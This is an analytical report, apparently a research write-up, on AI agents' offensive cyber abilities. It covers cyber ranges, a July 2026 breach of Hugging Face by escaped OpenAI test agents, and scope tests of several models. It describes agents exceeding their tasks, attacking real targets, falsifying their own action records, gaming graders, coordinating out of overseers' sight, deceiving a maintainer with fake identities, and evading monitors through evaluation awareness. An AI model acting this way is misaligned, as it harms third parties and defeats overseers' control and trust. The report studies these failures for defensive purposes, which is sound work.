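The missing alerts may matter more than anything else on this list, because they let an agent retry without consequence. With unlimited tries and nobody watching, the agent that succeeds on half its tries eventually finishes every time. If defenders notice 5% of its failed tries and throw it out when they do, it gets past each step with a probability of about 95%, and its completion rate falls to 21%. These numbers are invented, but they show how even poor detection can add up over a long chain. A more careful agent might make fewer noisy mistakes, but the existing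 ranges give it no reason to be careful.

Experts also built the networks with weaknesses arranged into a route from start to finish. A real network might have no complete route, or it might have several that its owner doesn't know about. The US models in the Kimi K3 comparison had another advantage over the public versions that an attacker could buy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the institutes switched off the system-level safeguards that are on in those versions.

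That is reasonable in a test of what the models can do, because safeguards can fail. But the US results don't show what an ordinary customer could get the products to do. This distinction is less useful for open-weight models because, as AISI notes, anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards and run it where the developer can't monitor it.

Scores may also count some things they shouldn't. In July, AISI reported that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the goal by an unintended route may be showing skill, but perhaps not the skill the score is supposed to measure. In another evaluation, agents acted against real people and organisations, so a test environment doesn't always confine the agents.

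AISI has been working since the spring on ranges with monitoring, active defences and incident response. No post title on its blog up to late October 2026 announces results from one. Until such results appear, claims about how AI agents perform against a competent security team go beyond what these ranges have measured.

### A weakness that nobody had planted

AISI's ranges have had few independent checks. CAISI, another government's evaluator, took part in the Kimi K3 assessment but used the same range.

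AISI also ran the nearest thing to a test on a real network, using several frontier models to search its cloud-based research platform for configuration mistakes. One model found a five-step chain that would let an ordinary user move laterally and reach other users' work and data without any action by the victims. Finding it cost less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost less than £1,000. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

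This case answers one objection to the ranges, that their designers put the weaknesses there. However, the attack chain was much shorter than those in the ranges, and AISI was examining its own system with no defenders trying to stop the attack. The case is fairly encouraging for network owners, because finding the route cost a few hundred pounds and gave AISI the chance to close it before anyone else found it.

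### How ASD used the results in April 2026

ASD published two notices on frontier models that month, one before AISI's results and one after. The first (ASD, 2026) appeared on 9 April, two days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and relied largely on the company's own claims. ASD told organisations to expose fewer systems to outside networks, divide their networks into separate parts, use AI to look for flaws in software they develop, and build several layers of defence.

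It also asked them to adopt a "patch every day mentality" and to consider installing all patches regardless of severity, because attackers can chain minor flaws together. If a patch halves an attacker's chance of completing one necessary step, it also halves the chance of completing the whole chain, even if the flaw looked minor. The benefit is smaller if the attacker can take another route.

ASD's second notice (ASD, 2026), dated 30 April and updated on 8 May, could draw on AISI's evaluation. It highlighted the most important finding, that Mythos Preview was the first model to join individual tasks into a complete intrusion, though it was not dramatically better than earlier models at the tasks themselves. The notice also repeated the caveat about the lack of defenders and alerts.

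ASD then drew a more reassuring conclusion than the evidence allows. It said the model often failed in more complex environments or at network divisions, particularly between IT and OT, and needed extra human guidance. It inferred that existing controls, properly implemented, still slow down AI-enabled attacks. But AISI mentions no such guidance in its post and attributes the Cooling Tower failure to the IT sections. The Last Ones also has four subnets, and Mythos Preview completed it three times. Existing controls may well work, but a range without defenders can't show that they do. Soon after ASD's update, AISI reported that the newer checkpoint had completed Cooling Tower, which had been the main example supporting ASD's conclusion.

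ASD also expected attackers' capability to depend increasingly on how much computing power and time they have, because Mythos Preview was still improving when its budget ran out. That remains plausible for most of the models AISI has tested. But the newer Mythos checkpoint levelled off before the limit, so extra tokens alone might not have made its failed attempts succeed.

ASD's warning about access looks sounder. The agency told organisations that they could no longer safely assume attackers would be many months behind the best models. AISI's July comparison put the lag for open-weight models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for those released between January and September 2025. If an organisation replaces its oldest systems once a year, a capability could move from a restricted model to a freely downloadable one between two rounds of replacement.

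## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach and Australia's assessment of it

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for researchers. Unlike the networks in AISI's ranges, these systems belonged to a working company with a security team, and nobody had told the agents to attack it.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to turn a specified software weakness into a working attack on a target program and, as in the CTF puzzles, retrieve a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off their cyber safeguards. It ran them in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet, but the containment failed. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model, which it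 had trained to be highly persistent and didn't intend to release. The publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

### From the test to a real company

OpenAI started the ExploitGym runs on 7 July with at least tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. The next day, some of them began leaving messages for one another in a shared internal service. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents on the main unsanctioned message board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for the research organisation METR, and Greenblatt for another, Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' transcripts.

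The main events were as follows:

- 10 July: an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials on the public internet and posted them to the board.
- 11 July: agents got Hugging Face's servers to disclose data and later to run the agents' own code. Hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in.
- 12 July: the attack spread to several parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Many agents, including the leading ones, stopped at the same moment for reasons the investigators could not establish.
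- 13 July: Hugging Face shut out the agents that were still active.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
- 20 July: OpenAI found evidence that its agents were probably responsible. It said so publicly the next day.
- 26 August: OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood published theirs.

According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code on a single server to having administrator-level access in several groups of servers. Along the way, they took over an application that another organisation was running on a cloud service and used it as a base.

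*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces part of Hugging Face's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions. The timeline begins on 9 July because it includes the agents' preparations on that outside base. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar benchmark. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets.

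The agents did little harm compared with what their access allowed. They mostly looked for material about their test, whereas an extortionist could have copied or destroyed far more. Hugging Face still had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to an autonomous agent system but does not identify its owner. The company considered that the system might have used either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without safeguards. The system had escaped from a test, but the intrusion looked like a crime to Hugging Face, which reported it to law enforcement.

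OpenAI was slow to recognise its own role in the breach. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to agents that were attacking its own infrastructure. These investigations uncovered files that included Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced because of the intrusion. OpenAI therefore discovered its role partly because its agents had also breached its own infrastructure.

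### Warning signs from May onwards

The behaviour first appeared in training, on a task unrelated to hacking. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files it could not reach. It worked on the problem for a long time and tried and failed to get internet access through an internal service. Within days, other agents were leaving each other notes, and by 26 May an internal team had seen both the notes and some forbidden internet access.

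A month later, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call traced the activity to the test and advised that it did not need to be stopped. The agents continued until the service broke down on 4 July. OpenAI then took the service offline, repaired it and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time how significant the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. In June, at least, the monitoring worked as intended, and the mistake was the decision to let the run continue.

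### Australia's notice of 24 July

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published its assessment on 24 July, three days after OpenAI's first public statement and a month before the detailed reports. It concluded that the test showed advanced AI systems are increasingly able, on their own, to reason about objectives, adapt to changing circumstances, find other routes to success, and combine technical actions into sophisticated attack sequences. It also pointed out that the safeguards were off, so the test did not reflect normal deployment.

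The transcripts contain a lot of reasoning about objectives, some of it quite careful. One agent considered a trick to fool the software that would grade its work. It dropped the idea after estimating that the trick would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might ruin its result in more than 20%.

But the agents' most important premise was false. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They held these flags back because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts to see how they got each one. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI had not set up this check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags, without breaking into a company to look for a better way to cheat. Defenders therefore can't predict an agent's targets by asking what it would gain from attacking them.

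ASD's claim about adaptation is well supported. After an agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. The agents also divided the work, named coordinators and developed rules for who could veto an action. They adapted less well to things they couldn't observe. They repeatedly mispredicted when their own systems would reset, and when Hugging Face cut off one agent's access, the agent mistook the error for an overloaded server and decided to wait.

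The agents found alternative routes, but none led to success. They tried to replace the programs they were supposed to attack with easier versions, falsify the records of their actions and interfere with the grading. OpenAI writes that the group "successfully completed its objectives", while Wijk and colleagues found that, by 13 July, the agents had not discovered a general way to fool the scorer. Both statements can be true if OpenAI means the objectives of the intrusion, but the intrusion was only a partial success because it didn't produce what the agents wanted from it.

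The evidence is strongest for the claim about attack sequences. The agents gained initial access, obtained higher privileges, moved laterally and copied data out without human direction. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written while OpenAI was still investigating, calls the techniques mundane and the autonomy new. That seems about right for the overall pattern, though the later reports also describe several previously unknown software flaws that the agents found and used.

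ASD could not have known how much of this depended on cooperation between agents, because OpenAI first disclosed the message board on 5 August, twelve days after the notice (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Wijk and colleagues think the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own result so that others could learn from them, which a lone agent has no reason to do. AISI's ranges measure what one agent can do with a fixed budget, so their scores may be a poor guide to what several hundred agents can do together.

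Hugging Face detected the intrusion and its staff ended it, but by then the agents had been active for two days. 11 July was a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that they did not always do so before.

### ASD's advice on using agents in defence

After the breach, the Australian Signals Directorate still encouraged organisations to adopt agents, beginning with clearly defined, lower-risk uses, and called them a potentially powerful "force multiplier" for defenders. Most of its recommendations repeat the joint guidance of May, but it gave more weight to the connections between agents than that guidance did. It also asked for explicit limits on how far an agent may plan and act by itself, and for a way to interrupt an agent while it is working.

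Hugging Face's response supports the case for defensive agents. An LLM that sorts security alerts helped spot the intrusion. The company then had agents go through a log of more than 17,000 events, and it estimates that they did in hours what usually takes days.

Hugging Face first gave the log to commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, a problem ASD didn't mention. The company switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving its network. It advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it.

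Log analysis fits ASD's advice to start with low-risk uses because the agent only has to read, but the agent's conclusions can still be wrong. Wijk and colleagues also used AI agents to read their transcripts, and at various points these agents missed a large amount of data, invented differences between two datasets and played down plainly malicious behaviour. If an analysis agent wrongly reports that an intruder never reached the customer database, a company could fail to warn its customers.

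OpenAI had two of the controls that ASD recommends, isolation and monitoring. The agents got around the isolation, and in June the staff didn't act on what the monitoring showed. The ability to interrupt agents helps only if the person on call has the authority to use it and a rule for when to do so.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

In its notice, ASD took the agents to be trying to obtain the solution to the benchmark. Hugging Face, working from its own evidence, also described the whole intrusion as an attempt to steal the test solutions. But Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, think most of the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. Many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal.

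The investigators had an AI model examine the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and tag each reason it found. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
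| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model classified each agent by a single main motive, the motive was the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. The two motives are also hard to separate, because a record of another agent's attempt might show both the answer and how the scorer treated it.

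Transcripts are also limited as evidence of motive because the reason a model gives in its chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem, may not be what caused its action. But the agents' stated interest in the scorer matches what they did. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contain falsified records of the agent's own actions, though all the cases the investigators found were small tests.

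An agent trying to find an answer has no further reason to attack once it has found one, but an agent trying to fool whatever checks its work also has reason to target logs and monitoring. In this case, the agents' reasoning was almost entirely about automated checks, with only rare and weak signs of an intention to deceive people.

The agents often recognised that they were going beyond their task. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

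A few agents observed limits. One vetoed a proposal to email a real researcher, which it considered social engineering (tricking people to gain access). Another refrained from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, though it went on using stolen credentials. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who worked on the company's timeline, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This fits the limited damage. However, most of the agents' misgivings changed nothing, and the limits they observed depended on individual agents' judgement.

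"Pursuing an objective" only loosely describes what happened. OpenAI's objective was to measure hacking skill. The agents' assigned objective was to use one particular weakness, but they pursued a passing score by any means, and some gave even that up to help the group.

### The case that the test was at fault

A more reassuring reading is that OpenAI designed and contained its test badly. It told very persistent models to hack, turned off safeguards that might have stopped them, and gave many of them impossible tasks. SANS Internet Storm Center argues that such a test measures an upper limit rather than normal behaviour. OpenAI calls the breach an "outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents.

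OpenAI's internal evaluations contain 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If OpenAI counted each task once, the agents discussed at most 213 tasks, including no more than 15 of the 700 that some model has solved.

Weak containment explains how the agents reached Hugging Face better than it explains why they tried. Their instructions told them to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI did not ask for an attack on an outside company, and the agents' reasoning shows many of them understood this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

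An event that is rare for any one agent can still be likely in a large test. If one agent in 10,000 finds a way out, and the agents are independent, the chance that at least one of 20,000 does so is about 86%. In this case, the other agents could then read how that agent did it. Anyone who runs this many agents should plan for outliers.

Schneier compares the breach to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped its author's control, and asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under US computer fraud law. It makes little difference to Hugging Face whether the agents or the test was at fault, since OpenAI was responsible for both.

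SANS Internet Storm Center also warned in July that OpenAI's account was self-reported and might double as marketing for its models. Hugging Face's timeline and the transcripts have since confirmed the main facts. The outside review was limited because OpenAI chose the dates, agreed on the questions in advance and could remove non-public information. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI, and its analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation.

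### Would it happen outside a test?

The strongest evidence that something similar could happen in deployment comes from OpenAI's account of the training. Agents were sometimes rewarded for completing a task by breaking the rules of their environment, which makes a model more likely to do so again. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the research model and found that agents increasingly probed systems they had no legitimate reason to access. The overall frequency of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but serious ones, such as those sharing data, increased sharply.

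The spreadsheet task of 8 May is probably more relevant to an ordinary company than the attack. Office workers are often given tasks they can't complete because a link has expired or someone forgot to grant access to a folder, and they would normally ask a colleague for help. OpenAI's agent had no internet access and kept looking for a way around the restriction.

GPT-5.6 Sol agents made up about 5% of those involved in the attack, but that figure depends on how many Sol agents OpenAI had launched as well as on how readily each one joined. The attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July involved another internal model, which picked up material left behind by earlier agents. The involvement of different models suggests that the behaviour was not unique to one, though all of them came from the same company.

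However, OpenAI reports that its production safeguards make a large difference. After the breach, it built a test to measure how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall by more than 99% when the model had the harness and standing instructions that customers get. OpenAI also found that its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

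These are preliminary results from the company with the most to gain from them, and "could fall" may describe the best case. A hundredfold reduction in the 700 attackers would still have left seven, and one agent was enough to find the credentials and share them. Seven agents would probably have achieved much less than 700, but a single agent can delete a database if a customer gives it broad access.

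### Similar incidents at other companies

Other companies' agents have also escaped from tests, not just OpenAI's. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports, citing METR, that Anthropic has disclosed incidents in which agents left their test environments to cheat on tasks. METR had also documented dozens more cases of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. Wijk and colleagues add that improvised message boards have appeared in incidents with other companies' agents.

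The Anthropic cases and the Hugging Face breach both involved cheating, which counts against blaming everything on one company's mistakes. But they don't show that agents elsewhere would cooperate on the scale seen in the breach. OpenAI describes the breach as the first known case in which a group of agents attacked without authorisation.

Incidents that look alike may have separate causes. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later described other incidents, involving AISI and the outside testing firm Irregular, as unconnected with the breach. Anyone counting such incidents should check whether several reports describe the same event, and whether the fault was in the model, the developer's test or an outside tester's setup.

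### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The three readings make different predictions, so researchers could test them in a properly isolated copy of the evaluation. If the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, showing them exactly how it worked should remove most of their interest in Hugging Face, whereas agents that wanted solutions would keep looking for them. Researchers could also put a solution within easy reach and see whether the agents took it and stopped.

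Rerunning the test with only solvable tasks could show how much the test was at fault. OpenAI's figures suggest that far fewer agents would then leave their assigned work. This change would improve the test, but it would not show that the same agents are safe in an office where some tasks are impossible.

The most useful experiment for deployment would give agents long, ordinary assignments, including some they can't complete, with production safeguards on and with realistic access to other systems. OpenAI's hundredfold figure comes from hacking tasks, which its production systems are supposed to recognise and block, but a request to reconcile two spreadsheets would not trigger those defences. The experiment would also need many thousands of runs, because a few hundred could easily miss behaviour that occurs once in 10,000.

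None of these experiments would explain where the behaviour came from. METR wants companies to log such incidents and to have independent researchers investigate the worst of them, including how an agent's motives arose from its training. That question was outside the scope of the review by Wijk and colleagues, as was whether the breach belonged to a wider pattern. They also couldn't run new tests on the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the breach. That was a sensible precaution, but outsiders can now study the main attacker only through the records it left, some of which it had tried to falsify.

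## Tests of whether agents stay within their authorised task

The Hugging Face breach showed that large numbers of agents can leave their task, but one event can't show how often this happens. Evaluators measure the frequency with scope tests, which give an agent a legitimate task, a statement of what it may touch, and an opportunity to exceed those limits. They repeat the task many times and count the runs in which the agent takes an unauthorised action.

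In a capability test, the agent succeeds by doing what the evaluators told it to. GPT-6 Astra, for example, took over a hardened simulated network in every completed run of a newer AISI range, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). That result doesn't show whether it would attack a network that its instructions didn't mention. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range every time, yet it went beyond its scope in both of the AISI studies described below.

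Scope tests are also harder to score than tests of whether an agent retrieves a flag, because scorers must interpret the instructions to decide whether an action was authorised. In a July 2026 study, AISI defined cheating as any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action that an agent took to achieve the task's goal. This broad definition counts a forbidden shortcut the same as an attack on a third party. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model attempted to cheat at least sometimes, and that Sol did so in 12.6% of tests.

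### AISI's August 2026 study

AISI's study of 122 runs began as a capability test. In late July, AISI was using seven models to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. The agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt listed the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope. AISI let the agents use the live internet to download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking. On 28 July, its security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour.

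AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. The agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm. Sol's two actions were milder. It used outside accounts and services without authorisation and put attack code on a publicly reachable server, where it had no effect.

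The table combines AISI's counts with a figure from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which attributes nine of the ten runs to Mythos 5. The intervals use Wilson's method, as do those for the cyber ranges.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | 95% interval | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4–35.2% | 17 |
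| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–14.5% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8.0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5–14.4% | 19 |

The overall 8.2% depends heavily on which models AISI ran. It would have been about 21% if AISI had run only Mythos 5, and about 1% if it had left Mythos 5 out.

### Why runs and actions need separate counts

Dividing the 19 out-of-scope actions by the 122 runs gives 16%, almost twice the share of runs in which an agent went out of scope. One run accounted for seven of the 19 actions, according to a summary quoted in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026). An agent that sets out to deceive a maintainer will probably research the person, open accounts and send messages, which an analyst could count as one action or several. The share of runs measures how often agents leave their task, while the number of actions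 gives a rough idea of how far they go afterwards.

The runs also influenced each other. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and later agents found and used them. Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, so its one bad run might have gone differently without Mythos 5 in the study. The intervals in the table are probably too narrow because they treat the runs as independent.

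### The September 2026 simulation

AISI then tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with no access to real people. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model worked in a sandbox without internet access and began with a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task. AISI recorded whether it carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack on simulated targets outside the task's scope. The cyber classifiers were again switched off.

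GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5's result comes from a smaller set of tests, as Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes.

The number of completed attacks depends on a model's skill as well as its willingness to attack. A weaker model that tries to deceive a maintainer and fails would score zero, so some of the gap between the models may reflect skill. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since AISI also found that Astra had a higher overall rate of unsanctioned attack activity than the two older models.

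OpenAI's safety overview for Astra ranks the same two models the other way round, concluding from the company's own evaluations that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in a simulated deployment, Astra received 34 serious flags across 54,218 tasks and Sol received 73. Both rankings could be right if Astra behaves better in most work but worse on a difficult hacking task that has already gone badly. A buyer would then need to know what kind of work the agent will do before comparing the two models.

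### Were the instructions clear enough?

In the July runs, AISI did not tell the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet, or that they should avoid deceiving people. AISI had not previously been sure that models trained to behave well needed such instructions. Some prompts were also misconfigured, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that it had to leave the scope to solve the task.

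That accounts for only part of the behaviour, because AISI reports that in some runs agents acted the same way even though they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended. For the Astra simulation, AISI also tried stricter instructions that limited the scope to named parts of the local environment, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. In some runs it reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead on the grounds that the action was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

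Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated. A person who answered "no" might have stopped some of these attacks, so the result applies best to organisations that leave agents running with nobody available to answer.

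Clearer limits can help some models stay within their authorised task. Anthropic studied incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified its target as real but treated it as part of the exercise. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

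### Scenarios that invite the behaviour

An evaluator can raise or lower the rate at which an agent exceeds its authorised task by choosing where the run starts. Anthropic built a hacking task whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, and Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. For an analysis published in October, Anthropic replayed a test in which Mythos 5 had targeted a real GitHub project, starting from a particular point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

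| Test, with month of publication | Starting point | What counts | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, August | Start of the task | Any unsanctioned action | Mythos 5 20.9%, Sol 2.9% |
| AISI, September | After a summary of failed attempts | A completed supply-chain attack | Astra 29.2%, Sol 6.3%, GPT-5.5 0% |
| Anthropic, September | A task with no solution in scope | Willingness to take a severely harmful action | Mythos 5 about 80%, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% |
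| Anthropic, October | A chosen point in the July transcript | Starting the GitHub attack | Mythos 5 83%, three others 0–13% |

Starting a test close to the moment of decision gives evaluators more failures to study for the same money, but the resulting rate only measures how often the agent attacks once it is in that situation. Estimating how often it would attack in ordinary use requires multiplying that rate by the chance of reaching the situation, which none of these tests measures. The rates of 29.2% and 20.9% do not establish that Astra is worse than Mythos 5.

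Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use, where nobody has instructed them to carry out a cyberattack, but some evidence gives reason for caution. The testing firm Irregular built a network for a fictional company and gave its agents routine work such as researching documents and maintaining backups. In some situations, the agents turned to offensive hacking. The flagged cases in OpenAI's simulation were also ordinary. In one, Astra extracted a service credential and used it to read Slack messages, and in another it altered a deployment script to get past a safeguard.

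### The missing safeguards

AISI switched off the models' safeguards in both studies, as it had on its earlier ranges. A scope test run this way measures how a model behaves without one layer of protection, so the rate it produces is a poor estimate of how often a protected product would cause harm.

Anthropic checked whether its safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth. The classifiers on its general-release model, Fable 5, would have blocked all three. The classifiers that block dangerous autonomous actions in products such as its coding agent, Claude Code, would have blocked two. New monitors that review a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

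This evidence is useful, but it comes from the developer and covers incidents whose details Anthropic already knew. It also doesn't show what an agent would do after being blocked. In July, AISI's agents kept looking for other routes when one failed, so a fair test would leave the safeguards on and let the run continue. OpenAI's check after the Hugging Face breach, with its figure of more than 99%, came closer to such a test, though it measured attacks on infrastructure during a hacking benchmark.

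AISI agrees that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block what Astra did. It warns that sandboxing and monitoring may also be needed, and that both could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee. In its October post on the incident, AISI says a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. AISI studies the model's behaviour separately because people increasingly give agents long tasks without supervision.

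### Models that recognise a test

If a model suspects it is being tested, the measured rate can be too high or too low. The model may behave better than usual because it expects to be graded, or worse because it thinks the people it is deceiving don't exist. AISI considers this the main limitation of its September results.

The July runs took place on the real internet, but it is unclear what the agent believed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent thought it more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real". The agent still seems to have decided that the developers it was targeting were part of the exercise.

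AISI investigated whether that belief explained the attack. Its researchers put Mythos 5 into simulated copies of the evaluation with a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether continuing would cause harm. When they edited the summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

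*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The model also gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. According to the Indian Express, it never gave bad reasons for thinking they were real. A merely confused model would probably make both mistakes at least occasionally. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat unsanctioned actions as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation.

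Anthropic found something similar when it replayed another Mythos 5 incident, in which the model had uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. Making it clearer that the environment was real hardly changed the model's behaviour, but unambiguous evidence made it stop, so its beliefs about whether the environment was real may still have mattered. AISI's edited summaries have a related weakness, since a model that already suspects it is in a simulation can treat the sentence "this person is real" as part of the simulation.

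Good results are open to the same doubt. In Anthropic's replication, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspects that changes to their training helped. But whenever the two newer models did act harmfully, they had first said that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the evaluation explains the newer models' behaviour. If awareness explains it, the improvement could disappear in deployment. Transformer raises the same worry about Astra's good results in OpenAI's tests, because Astra is remarkably aware of being evaluated.

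Better simulations would reduce the problem but may never remove it. Giving agents real targets instead is unacceptable when the behaviour under study is an attack on strangers. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

### From one run to a whole deployment

A rate per run also needs a sensible denominator. Anthropic's incidents, which included break-ins at real companies, involved seven runs. The company searched roughly 481 million transcripts for others and found none of similar or worse severity, which gives a rate of about one run in 69 million. But most of those agents probably had no chance to attack anyone. A first scan found signs of internet access or similar in 9.2 million transcripts. Counting only those gives a rate of about one in 1.3 million.

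The number of incidents an organisation has depends on the incident rate and on how much work it gives its agents. OpenAI's simulation produced 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks, or about 0.063% if each flag came from a different task. At that rate, a company whose agents complete 5,000 similar tasks a week would expect about three flagged tasks a week. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one in a week is 1 − (1 − 34/54,218)⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 96%. Sol's rate is more than twice as high as Astra's, but a company that switched from Sol to Astra and then tripled its use of agents would have more flagged tasks than before.

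Failures in real tasks are unlikely to be independent. If one carelessly granted permission causes most of them, the company may have several quiet months and then dozens of incidents in a day. Agents that can find each other's leftover accounts, as they did in July, make these clusters more likely.

A small test with no failures gives little assurance at this scale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Five models stayed in scope throughout AISI's August study, but they had only 44 runs between them, and that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 8%. At that rate, agents would leave their task in about 400 of 5,000 runs.

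## Attackers who run agents: the GTG-1002 and ARTEX campaigns

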